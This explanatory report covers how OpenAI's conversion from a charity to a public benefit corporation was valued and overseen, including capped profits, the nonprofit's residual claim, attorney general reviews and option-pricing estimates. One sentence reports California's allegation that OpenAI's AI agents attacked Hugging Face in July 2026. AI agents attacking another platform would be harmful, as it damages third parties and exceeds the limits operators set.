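# Valuing and safeguarding the public's stake when a nonprofit AI lab becomes a for-profit company

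## The legal basics and OpenAI's path from charity to company

A nonprofit conversion transfers ownership of a charity's business to private investors. American health insurers and hospitals have gone through conversions since the 1980s. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was founded as a charity in 2015 and completed its own conversion in October 2025. US law allows such deals only if the charity receives fair value for what it gives up and keeps using what it receives for its charitable purpose. Both conditions are harder to apply to an AI lab than to a hospital, because there are few comparable sales to price a lab by and a purpose such as safe AI for everyone's benefit isn't tied to a particular building or group of patients.

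### Why a charity has no owners

A business corporation belongs to its shareholders, who elect the directors and may divide the profits among themselves. A charity, which in the United States is usually a nonprofit corporation, has directors but no shareholders. It may run a surplus, pay reasonable salaries and own valuable property, but it may not give any of that surplus or property to its founders, directors or donors as a return on what they put in. Lawyers call this ban the nondistribution constraint, and federal tax law makes a similar ban a condition of a charity's tax exemption. Someone who gave OpenAI a million dollars in 2016 therefore received no ownership stake. The money became a charitable asset, meaning property that the nonprofit must use for its stated purpose.

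Part of the reason is trust, since people give more readily when nobody can take the gift for themselves. The other part is that the public forgoes tax revenue to support charities, and it would be a poor bargain if founders could collect that subsidy during the unprofitable years and then keep the profits. Meta made this argument to California's attorney general in December 2024. According to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*, Meta warned that startups would learn to use nonprofit tax status until they began to make money. As a competitor, Meta had a commercial interest in slowing OpenAI down, but that does not affect whether the argument is sound.

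The ban still allows a charity to sell a building, a patent or its whole business, provided the buyer pays fair value. Fair value is the price that a willing, informed buyer and seller would agree on when neither is forced to trade. After such a sale, the charity holds money instead of the property and is no poorer. If the price is too low, the difference is a gift to the buyer. A charity that sells a $100 million business for $60 million has given private owners $40 million of charitable property, even if the contract calls the deal a sale.

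*OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure* (Beaty, 2024) explains the tax side of the same rule. Assets given to a tax-exempt organisation have to stay in the charitable sector, so when the organisation becomes a for-profit company, it generally has to pay their fair market value to another charity. Some of the experts interviewed for the article thought that OpenAI's for-profit side would owe such a payment for any assets transferred to it, even if the nonprofit survived.

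Fair value determines how much money the charity receives, but that money remains tied to the charity's purpose. In a letter to OpenAI on 6 December 2024, a California deputy attorney general wrote that under clauses in its founding documents, its assets "are irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose". If the original use has failed or the charity can no longer carry it out, courts apply cy pres (from the Norman French for "as near"), a rule that sends the assets to a purpose as close as possible to the first. For example, if donors endowed a fund to treat a disease that medicine has since wiped out, a court might direct the money to a related disease, but it would not let the trustees build a sports stadium. Conversions raise this issue because a charity set up to run a hospital needs a new use for its money once it has sold the hospital.

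### Why the attorney general acts for the public

Shareholders who think their directors sold the company too cheaply can sue. A charity has no shareholders, and the people it exists to help are usually too many and too loosely defined to bring a case, so the states give the task to the attorney general, the state's chief law officer. The California Attorney General's *Dissolution of Charitable Entities* describes the job as protecting charitable assets for the beneficiaries and ensuring that donations go to their intended use. In OpenAI's case, the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the beneficiaries as "all of humanity" and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, as their representative.

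Delaware and California share the role for OpenAI, because the nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and operates and holds assets in California. In its agreement with OpenAI of 27 October 2025 (the California memorandum), the California Attorney General (2025) relied on a state charity-supervision statute that also covers out-of-state nonprofits doing business or holding assets in California. The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority, can also step in because it grants the tax exemption.

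An attorney general's power over a deal depends partly on the kind of charity. Under California's general rule, reproduced in Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5913*, a charity must give the attorney general 20 days' written notice before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets outside its ordinary activities. A stricter rule, in Public.Law's *CA Corp Code Section 5914*, requires nonprofit health facilities to get the attorney general's written consent before they transfer a material amount of their assets to a for-profit company. The stricter rule does not apply to an AI lab, because it is not a health facility.

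Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA who has studied OpenAI, told Beaty that the charitable purpose must win whenever it conflicts with a for-profit partner's interests, and that ensuring this is the duty first of the charity's board, then of regulators, such as the attorney general, and courts. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, said in the same article that regulators mostly examine how a board reached its decision, not whether it found the best one, and that they often defer to directors who have no money at stake. If he is right, a careful and disinterested board could accept a mediocre price with little objection from regulators. Conflicts of interest would also matter a great deal, because they remove that deference.

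An attorney general also has powers outside charity law, and it is easy to confuse the two in recent news about OpenAI. On 16 November 2026 California sued both the OpenAI Foundation, the new name of the original nonprofit, and the company it controls, according to ABC News's *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate controls, and that in July 2026 its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The claims rest on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law. Here the state is protecting computer users and the public at large, and the charity is a defendant. Any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of the assets that the same office has a duty to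 protect.

### The forms a conversion can take

The simplest form of conversion is an asset sale, in which the charity sells its business to a company for cash or shares, then uses the proceeds to make grants. The contract states the price, so a regulator can compare it with an appraisal.

In a merger, the charity's corporation, or the subsidiary that runs its business, combines with a company, and all its property and debts transfer to the combined company in one step. If the charity itself ceases to exist, another charity has to receive the payment. Often the parties create a new foundation for this.

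A nonprofit can become a for-profit company without a buyer. It amends its charter so that it can issue shares, and keeps its staff, contracts and name. Since nobody has bargained over a price, the public's protection depends on who receives the new shares. No charitable value is lost if a charity receives all of them, but any shares that go to someone else must be matched by a payment of equal value.

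The drop-down is the easiest form to overlook. The charity moves its business into a wholly owned subsidiary, which later sells shares to investors. The transfer itself leaves the charity as rich as before, but the charity can lose value later if the subsidiary sells shares for less than they are worth. Suppose the subsidiary's business is worth $200 million, but the parties appraise it at $100 million and investors put in $50 million. Based on the appraisal, the investors receive a third of the shares (50 out of 150). With their money the company is worth $250 million, so their third is worth about $83 million. They have gained about $33 million at the charity's expense, though no contract shows a sale of charitable property. The subsidiary can repeat this at every funding round. The best-known precedent is Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets into a for-profit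 subsidiary in the 1990s. Two foundations eventually received more than $3 billion in stock, according to The Markup.

OpenAI has used more than one of these forms. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary and took in investors there, which is a drop-down. In 2025 it changed that subsidiary from a limited liability company to a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit never became a company, and OpenAI and the two states called the 2025 deal a "recapitalization". The deal is still a conversion in the broad sense, because private investors now hold most of the shares in what was a charity's business.

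A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that its directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. Delaware created the form in 2013, and the online education platform Coursera is one example (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). A PBC has owners and may pay them dividends, and its status as a PBC does not make its assets charitable. The name causes confusion in California, where the statutes use "public benefit corporation" for a type of nonprofit.

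### OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI incorporated as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. Its founders included Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and Elon Musk, who later sued it. Under its incorporation papers, its purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. In tax filings, it described its aim as AI that safely benefits humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (quoted in Beaty). Its current mission, as the Delaware Department of Justice summarizes it, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity.

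Training large models turned out to cost billions of dollars, more than donors were likely to give. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and offered investors returns up to a contractual cap, with everything above the cap going to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control of the whole structure, and in November 2023 it used that control to fire Altman. It reinstated him after a majority of employees threatened to quit. The nonprofit's legal powers hadn't changed, but its directors had learned how hard it was to use them when the company's staff objected.

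In September 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to move control of its core business from the nonprofit to a public benefit corporation. Jennings opened her review on 9 October. By then investors valued the company at $157 billion, and Bret Taylor, the chair of the nonprofit's board, was promising that the nonprofit would receive "full value" for its stake in any restructuring. In a letter of 6 December, California asked how OpenAI would transfer assets out of the nonprofit and what they were worth.

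OpenAI announced its plan at the end of that month. The Markup noted that OpenAI confirmed it wanted to set up a PBC but did not say that control would move there. The Delaware Department of Justice later said that the original proposal would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing the for-profit business. Because the department had examined the proposal itself, its description deserves more weight than a company announcement.

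On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed course, and Altman told employees that the nonprofit would stay in control. He credited conversations with civic leaders and with the offices of the two attorneys general. Former employees and other charities had petitioned both offices to block the restructuring, and Musk's lawsuit was heading for trial. OpenAI still planned to turn the for-profit arm into a PBC and remove the profit caps. O'Brien and Beaty reported that Taylor declined to say what share of the new company the nonprofit would own.

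OpenAI recapitalized on 28 October 2025. Its for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, still under the nonprofit's control, as Fortune (2025) reported. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the shares, along with a warrant that entitles it to more if stated conditions are met. California and Delaware did not formally approve the deal, but agreed not to object in return for commitments on governance and safety. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had investigated for a year and a half and had won concessions to ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose.

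OpenAI next moved to sell shares to the public, announcing on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for an initial public offering. Filing confidentially let US securities regulators begin reviewing its papers before investors saw them. *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* (Bonifacic, 2026) quotes the company as saying it announced the filing because it expected the news to leak. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put the company's valuation at $852 billion. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that within days a coalition of 42 state attorneys general had opened an investigation into user safety, data practices and child protection. Like California's later lawsuit, that investigation concerns the company's conduct towards its users, not the charity's property.

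OpenAI has since delayed the offering. In September 2026 Altman ruled out a listing that year, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" given the public alarm over AI safety. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, treated the safety fears as valid but wondered whether the company found it easier to discuss fears about the future than its present concerns. Later news gives her doubt some support, though it does not prove that Altman's stated reason was false. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 1 December 2026) reported that OpenAI now expected to list in the first half of 2027. It was still trying to complete a private funding round, and had cut its target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors had shown less interest than it hoped. It had also lowered the valuation it sought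 from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. The delay means the Foundation's shares still have no public market price, more than a year after the recapitalization.

### Why OpenAI is the main case

OpenAI combines a charity's legal duties with a business that investors value at around a trillion dollars. Two attorneys general examined its restructuring for more than a year, and the public terms of the deal are unusually detailed. Its rivals Anthropic and xAI, Musk's AI company, started out as companies, and each incorporated as a PBC. They answer to investors, but no charity built their businesses and they hold no charitable assets of this kind. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in 2026, it had no nonprofit parent to compensate. O'Brien and Beaty called OpenAI unique among AI companies in having a PBC under a nonprofit board's control. Their claim does not rule out conversions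 by other AI charities, and a smaller research nonprofit could have moved its work into a company without attracting much notice.

Any conversion, whether of a lab or a hospital, raises four questions. How much is the charity's claim worth? Who decides that, and on whose behalf? What purposes may the charity use the proceeds for? Who enforces the terms once investors own most of the business?

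## What the OpenAI charity owned before the restructuring

Before anyone can price the OpenAI nonprofit's claim, they need to know what it consisted of. From 2019 the for-profit arm ran the business. Its investors and employees held contractual rights to a portion of its profits instead of ordinary shares, as Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* explains. The nonprofit held a bundle of rights over that arm:

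- a small profit share of its own, which press reports put at about 2%
- all profit above the investors' and employees' caps
- control of the arm's management
- the right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI) if OpenAI built it
- any intellectual property it had kept for itself

OpenAI's lawyers gave a shorter list in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general. They wrote that the charitable assets were "principally" the nonprofit's two financial stakes, meaning the small share and the profit above the caps. On that view, control is part of how OpenAI governs itself and doesn't need to be valued in money.

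### What each right was good for

The small share dates from 2019, when the nonprofit transferred assets to the new for-profit arm and took a capped stake in return. OpenAI's lawyers said the stake matched the assets' fair market value, based on an independent valuation requested by the nonprofit's board. OpenAI did not publish the stake's size. The 2% figure comes from November 2023 press reports cited in *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not for Private Gain, a coalition of former OpenAI employees, lawyers and nonprofits that opposed the restructuring.

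Testimony in the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit fits that figure. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said the nonprofit had contributed intellectual property valued at $60.8 million and could receive at most $6.08 billion for it. That maximum was 2.2% of all the capped claims, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). It is exactly 100 times the valuation, so OpenAI seems to have given the nonprofit the same multiple as its first investors. The share would have paid the nonprofit some money if OpenAI had become an ordinary success.

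The nonprofit would own any profit above the caps, which mattered if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. When it announced the structure, OpenAI (2019) said that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

Management control let the nonprofit's board run the business itself, whereas most controlling shareholders can only elect the directors who run it and vote on major transactions. OpenAI's nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which managed the for-profit arm under an operating agreement. In a May letter, Not for Private Gain (2025) described this structure and quoted the agreement, which put the duty to the mission above any obligation to make a profit. The board could therefore hold back a model, refuse a partnership or reinvest all the revenue. It could also keep a promise in OpenAI's Charter, the company's 2018 statement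 of principles, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI and start helping it. Because attorneys general supervise a charity's directors, they also had indirect oversight of the for-profit arm.

The nonprofit's right to govern AGI would have taken effect only once OpenAI built AGI, which it defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Sam Altman told Congress in May 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Microsoft's original deal was consistent with this, since it made Microsoft the preferred partner for commercializing only technology short of AGI (Fortune, 2019). The nonprofit could have kept AGI off the market, subsidized access to it or passed control to a public body.

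It is uncertain how much of this right survived until 2025. According to Not for Private Gain, Microsoft's rights still excluded AGI under the old structure. But at trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said the 2023 agreement had extended Microsoft's access to AGI. Molo was arguing for one side, but if he was right, the reservation was already weaker than the one Altman described to Congress.

The for-profit arm held the intellectual property rights to OpenAI's models, according to Transformer. The nonprofit governed that technology because it managed the company that owned it. OpenAI's word "principally" allows for other assets, but its letter doesn't list any. In it, OpenAI promises the nonprofit "access" to the new company's technology, which *What OpenAI told California’s attorney general* interprets as something like a commercial partner's licence, without ownership or control.

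### The order of payments

In an example TechCrunch used in 2019, an investor put $10 million into the first funding round, which capped returns at 100 times the investment. The investor could receive at most $1 billion. If the investment earned $400 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it earned $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $500 million.

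For the company as a whole, payment worked roughly as follows:

1. The nonprofit's board decided whether to pay out anything. Investors had agreed that OpenAI might never make a profit and could reinvest all its cash. Only directors without a financial stake could vote on payouts.
2. Any money paid out went to the holders of capped claims, who were the investors, the employees and the nonprofit itself (for its small share).
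3. A holder who reached the cap received nothing more.
4. After OpenAI had paid every capped claim in full, the nonprofit received everything that remained.

The right in step 4 is a residual claim, so its value depends on the caps, which limit how much the people paid first can take.

### How high the caps were

The well-known 100-fold cap applied only to the first round, whose backers included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. OpenAI negotiated caps with each investor and said in 2019 that it expected lower multiples in later rounds. By 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*.

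A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, or about seven times the money, GeekWire reported. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) gives the same target. When Musk's lawyer asked about the memo at the trial, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the return could just as easily have been zero. Schizer testified that OpenAI would have to make $275 billion to satisfy all the capped claims under the 2023 agreement. Microsoft's claim was about a third of that.

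The caps were also due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, according to press reports in 2023, a rate that would double them in just under four years. OpenAI had not acknowledged this when the forum post appeared. The Microsoft memo confirmed the increase for Microsoft's claim, which was also to rise with inflation until OpenAI had paid it in full.

Schizer questioned whether the nonprofit had struck a fair bargain, because Microsoft's capped claim was about 15 times as large as the nonprofit's. That comparison leaves out the residual, which was the nonprofit's main financial right. His objection to the 20% increases is stronger, because they reduced the residual. OpenAI called three experts to rebut his testimony, according to Local News Matters. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jury found for OpenAI on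 a threshold issue and did not decide the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. The verdict therefore leaves open whether the terms were fair to the charity.

OpenAI never published each investor's cap or the full operating agreement. In November 2025, just after the restructuring, Not for Private Gain wrote that nobody could fully assess the nonprofit's new stake without details of the caps it replaced. Some totals came out at the trial six months later, but they cover the 2023 terms and don't show what OpenAI promised anyone who invested later.

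### A formula for the nonprofit's claim

A simple formula shows how the two financial rights combine. Let V be the total value available to pay out, K the sum of all capped claims, and e the nonprofit's share of those claims. The nonprofit receives:

e × min(V, K) + max(V − K, 0)

The first part is the nonprofit's small share, which stops growing once V reaches K. The second is the residual, which is zero until then. The formula assumes that everyone with a capped claim receives money in proportion to it, and it leaves out taxes and debts.

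The table uses e = 2% and K = $1 trillion. This K is an invented figure, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| Total value (V) | From the 2% share | From the residual | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $0 | $10 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $0 | $20 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | $20 billion | $500 billion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $20 billion | $4 trillion | $4.02 trillion |

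The nonprofit gets two cents of each additional dollar of value below $1 trillion and all of each dollar above it. A 50% rise in value from $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion therefore multiplies its payment by 26.

The result is just as sensitive to K. With Schizer's figures for 2023 (K of $275 billion and a nonprofit share of $6.08 billion), a payout of $500 billion would give the nonprofit about $231 billion instead of $10 billion. K was probably higher than $275 billion in October 2025, because the annual increases had begun and OpenAI had raised more money. But an appraiser who doesn't know K can't tell whether the residual was a remote prospect or already valuable.

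Musk made a similar point on the witness stand. OpenAI's lawyer reminded him of earlier testimony that a company with capped profits was consistent with the agreements to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Musk answered that it depended on how high the cap was, and that with a "super high" cap OpenAI was really a for-profit, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). In the formula, a very high K leaves the nonprofit with little more than its 2%.

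Because of the 20% annual increases, the nonprofit's residual also depended on when investors were paid. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion and grows by 10% a year, while capped claims start at $500 billion and grow by 20% a year. The residual starts at $500 billion, but if OpenAI pays nothing out, the residual disappears after eight years, when the company and the claims are both worth about $2.1 trillion. The board was free to reinvest instead of paying investors, but each year of delay after 2025 would have increased the amount they could take before the nonprofit received its residual.

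At the other extreme, very rapid growth would have left almost everything to the nonprofit. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the restructuring, used the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of AGI's worldwide value to calculate that OpenAI could be worth $30.9 trillion. At that value, Microsoft would have received less than 1% under the old terms. This outcome is speculative, but OpenAI said it had caps because of outcomes like this.

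Obsolete also argued that because the caps matter only if OpenAI does extremely well, the fight to remove them meant investors must have seen a real chance of reaching them. Altman explained in May 2025 that caps had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many. OpenAI also told California that many potential investors had declined to take part because its structure didn't offer conventional, easily understood equity. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, doubted that a 100-fold cap made it hard to raise money. He is probably right about a cap that high, but a seven-fold cap like Microsoft's could well put off a new investor, though only one who thought the company might exceed it. In that case, the profit above the cap was worth something to the nonprofit. Some investors may have objected only to the complexity, but OpenAI has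 published nothing that shows how many.

### Whether a charity can sell control

Opponents of OpenAI's original plan of December 2024, which would have ended nonprofit control, had different objections. A coalition of California charities, foundations and labor groups focused on getting the nonprofit fair market value for what it gave up, according to Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. Not for Private Gain argued that the nonprofit shouldn't give up control at any price.

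Not for Private Gain, an open letter from April 2025, argued that control of a leading AI company directly serves the charity's purpose, because it allows the nonprofit to decide how the technology is developed and released. That purpose is not to raise money, and building AGI is only one way to pursue it. The signatories argued that no payment could buy the same influence elsewhere. They considered OpenAI's plan for the nonprofit to work on health care, education and science worthwhile but beside the point, and compared it to a nuclear-safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

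The signatories supported this with *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose as well as to protect its assets. An action that clearly threatens the purpose is outside the corporation's powers, even if directors with no personal interest approve it. If the signatories were right that losing control posed such a threat, the sale would have been unlawful even at a fair price.

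OpenAI's letter of 15 May answered the California coalition's petition. By then the company had agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and its lawyers denied that any sale or conversion was taking place. They dismissed Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit in February 2025 as irrelevant for that reason. They still treated the old structure as a means to an end, arguing that OpenAI has to work at the frontier of AI to influence how AGI turns out, and that this takes far more capital than donors could supply. Recent investors had made their money conditional on changes to the structure. The lawyers warned that without that money, companies with no charitable mission might end up with AGI. By this reasoning, a nonprofit with somewhat less power over a leading lab could do more good than one with full power over a lab that has fallen behind.

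Not for Private Gain had already replied that the argument from competition works only if humanity is better off when OpenAI reaches AGI before its rivals. The signatories thought the main reason to believe that was the nonprofit's legal duty to the public, which the original plan would have removed from the business. They also pointed out that the Charter counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI helps someone else build safe AGI. This objection is strong against the December plan but weaker against the May plan, which kept some nonprofit control.

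Obsolete opposed the deal but offered a better argument for trading control away. If OpenAI slowed down for safety, other companies could overtake it, so a truly independent nonprofit with $150 billion might achieve more by campaigning for binding rules on every developer than by controlling OpenAI. Control had also proved hard to use. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman in 2023, testified that Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's whole staff "changed the calculus" on how best to pursue the mission.

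These points make it hard to defend the view that no price could ever be enough. But a price is enough only if the charity can use the money to serve the same purpose at least as well. Obsolete's imagined nonprofit might meet that condition, but a nonprofit that gave up control of AGI to fund hospitals would not, however much it received.

Under the May plan, the dispute was over how much control the nonprofit would give up. Not for Private Gain's second letter explained that directors of a public benefit corporation must by default balance competing interests, even if a nonprofit appoints them. The nonprofit would exchange the power to manage the business for the power to choose directors with different duties. It would therefore give up some control even if OpenAI was right that the deal was not a sale, and the attorneys general still had reason to ask what it would receive in return.

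## Putting a price on the charity's claim

Between January and October 2025, the figure for what the OpenAI nonprofit should receive rose from about $30 billion to $130 billion, partly because OpenAI's market price rose and partly because the nonprofit got better terms. OpenAI has not published the valuation behind the final terms, so outsiders must test them with standard appraisal methods. These methods, which suit businesses with steady profits, work badly for a claim that pays little in most futures and trillions of dollars in a few.

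### From $30 billion to $167 billion

Before OpenAI had announced any plan, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen asked for at least $30 billion, about 20% of the company at the time. It made the request in *OpenAI’s For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*, a December 2024 letter to the two attorneys general. In January 2025 the press reported that OpenAI was considering roughly the same sum. But investors were already discussing a funding round at a valuation of $340 billion, more than double the previous valuation. Not for Private Gain calculated that $30 billion was about 19% of OpenAI at the old valuation and 9% at the new one.

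On 10 February 2025 a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of the company. OpenAI's board rejected the offer four days later, and Bret Taylor, its chair, said OpenAI was not for sale. In September OpenAI proposed giving the nonprofit a stake worth $100 billion. When the restructuring closed on 28 October, the stake was 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

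| Date | Figure for the nonprofit | Valuation of OpenAI | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $30 billion (press reports) | $157–340 billion | 9–19% |
| February 2025 | $97.4 billion (Musk's bid) | $157–340 billion | 29–62% |
| September 2025 | $100 billion (proposal) | $500 billion | 20% |
| October 2025 | $130 billion (closing) | $500 billion | 26%, plus a warrant |

The most recent figure for the stake comes from the nonprofit's tax filing for 2025, which The New York Times obtained. On 31 December 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held about $140.2 billion in shares and rights to about $26.8 billion more, according to the newspaper's account as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The rights are almost certainly the warrant, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing, describes them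 that way.

The published accounts of the filing do not explain how OpenAI valued either holding. If the Foundation still owned 26%, the value reported for its shares implies a company worth about $540 billion, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have simply reused October's $500 billion valuation. The Foundation had started the year with about $14 million on hand, but that figure plainly left out the market value of the small profit share and residual claim it already owned, so we can't conclude that the deal made it $167 billion richer.

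OpenAI's valuation has more than doubled since then. It raised $11 billion on 6 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The Foundation's 26% stake would be worth $325 billion at that valuation if it had not been diluted. But the Foundation's percentage falls whenever OpenAI issues shares to others, and OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. If all that money bought new shares and the $852 billion valuation included it, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22%, worth roughly $280 billion at the November valuation.

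### What the standard methods can and cannot price

Appraisers usually start with the income a business should produce. They forecast the cash it will generate each year and discount each amount for the wait and the risk:

value today = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here C₁ is the cash expected in the first year, C₂ in the second and so on, and r is the yearly return investors demand. At 10% a year, $100 due in ten years is worth about $39 today.

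An appraiser valuing OpenAI has little to put into this formula. Quartz (2026) reported from audited accounts that the company took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and had an operating loss of $20.92 billion. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), an investment analysis from the second quarter of 2026, compared $80 billion of committed computing costs for 2028 with projected revenue of roughly $62 billion. A few months later, revenue was already running at $50 billion a year, according to Deutscher's article. Because of near-term losses, nearly all the value depends on distant years, and forecasts go out of date so quickly that the appraiser is mostly guessing about those years.

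The method has a worse problem with a residual claim, because an appraiser normally works from an average forecast, which can hide the high outcomes in which the residual pays most. An average is reasonable for ordinary shares, since 26% of the company's average value is the same as the average value of a 26% stake. For the nonprofit's old claim, take the formula given earlier, with a 2% share and capped claims (K) of $1 trillion. Suppose OpenAI has a 95% chance of being worth $500 billion and a 5% chance of being worth $5 trillion. Its average value is $725 billion, which is below the caps, so an appraiser using the average would price the old claim at $14.5 billion. But the claim pays $10 billion in the first case and $4.02 trillion in the second, an average of about $210 billion.

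Comparison with similar companies avoids long forecasts. The appraiser finds a company with a known price, divides that price by its revenue, and applies the resulting multiple to the revenue of the company being valued. The closest match for OpenAI is Anthropic, but it was still private in October 2025. Even when it went public in November 2026, estimates of its value varied widely. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic debuted at $1.5 trillion, against early expectations of $2 trillion. One of its shareholders had suggested something closer to $1 trillion.

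OpenAI's own funding rounds are a better guide because investors put money into the same company, but they still leave a wide margin of uncertainty. In September 2026, investors were offering a valuation of $1.2 trillion while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). The $300 billion gap was more than twice the value of the Foundation's entire stake at closing.

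The valuation in a funding round also reflects what investors expect the company to become. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, sent in September 2025, pointed out that OpenAI's valuation had risen from $86 billion to about $500 billion in under two years, and attributed much of the increase to the expected change of structure. It proposed estimating what OpenAI would be worth with the caps still in place, subtracting that from $500 billion, and making the company pay at least the difference.

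This test addresses the right question about the $500 billion, because investors who expected the caps to be removed were already paying for something the nonprofit still owned. But the difference is closer to a maximum price than a minimum, since investors who paid all of it would gain nothing from removing the caps. The charity should accept no less than the value of what it gives up. That value can differ from the investors' maximum, because removing the caps might make the whole company more valuable by helping it raise money.

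Musk's offer was more than three times the reported $30 billion, which made that figure hard to defend as fair value. But the offer was a flawed measure of the right price. Musk owned a competing lab and was suing OpenAI, so he had reasons to bid other than the expected return. His lawyers told the court he would withdraw the offer if the board halted the conversion. The bid also covered the nonprofit's full control of OpenAI, part of which the Foundation kept in October. Nobody learned whether another buyer would have paid more, because the nonprofit wasn't holding an auction.

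Another estimate comes from Musk's lawsuit. In a January 2026 court filing, his expert witness, the financial economist C. Paul Wazzan, calculated that OpenAI had gained between $65.5 billion and $109.4 billion from Musk's early contributions, and Microsoft between $13.3 billion and $25.1 billion. Musk had donated about $38 million. Wazzan was estimating gains that a court might order the defendants to give back, not a sale price, and his answer depends on how much of OpenAI's success one credits to its first backers instead of to later staff and capital. An independent valuation in 2019 had put the intellectual property that the nonprofit contributed at $60.8 million. That valuation and Wazzan's estimate don't cover exactly the same things, but most of the gap comes from the choice of date, because OpenAI was an unproven research project in 2019 and was worth hundreds of billions of dollars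 by the time Wazzan made his calculation.

### Pricing the old claim as an option

Option pricing is the best-fitting method for valuing the residual. A call option is the right to buy something later at a price fixed now. It pays the amount by which the market price exceeds the fixed price, or nothing if the market price is lower. The nonprofit's residual worked the same way, with the total of the capped claims as the fixed price. Appraisers can therefore use the Black–Scholes formula, the standard tool for pricing options since the 1970s. Its inputs are the current value of the asset, the fixed price, the time left, an interest rate and the asset's volatility, which measures how widely its value swings from year to year.

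For an illustration, suppose OpenAI was worth $500 billion at closing and the capped claims came to $1 trillion, growing by 20% a year. OpenAI pays out nothing for ten years, then settles every claim at once. With an interest rate of 4%, the formula gives these values for the old claim, including the 2% share:

| Yearly volatility | Value of the old claim at closing |
|---|---|
| 40% | about $40 billion |
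| 60% | about $143 billion |
| 80% | about $264 billion |

The nonprofit received $130 billion in shares and a warrant that it valued at $26.8 billion in its tax filing two months later. On these assumptions, it came out far ahead if OpenAI's volatility was 40%, slightly ahead at 60% and about $100 billion behind at 80%. Nobody can observe a private lab's volatility directly. Forty percent is ordinary for a volatile technology stock, and a company that might build AGI or run out of money could well be above that.

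Black–Scholes also assumes that prices move in many small steps. If OpenAI's value depends on one sudden breakthrough, an appraiser has to list the possible outcomes instead and assign each a probability. This makes the guesswork explicit but does not remove it. One honest appraiser might put the chance of a value of $5 trillion or more at 2% and another at 10%, and neither could prove the other wrong.

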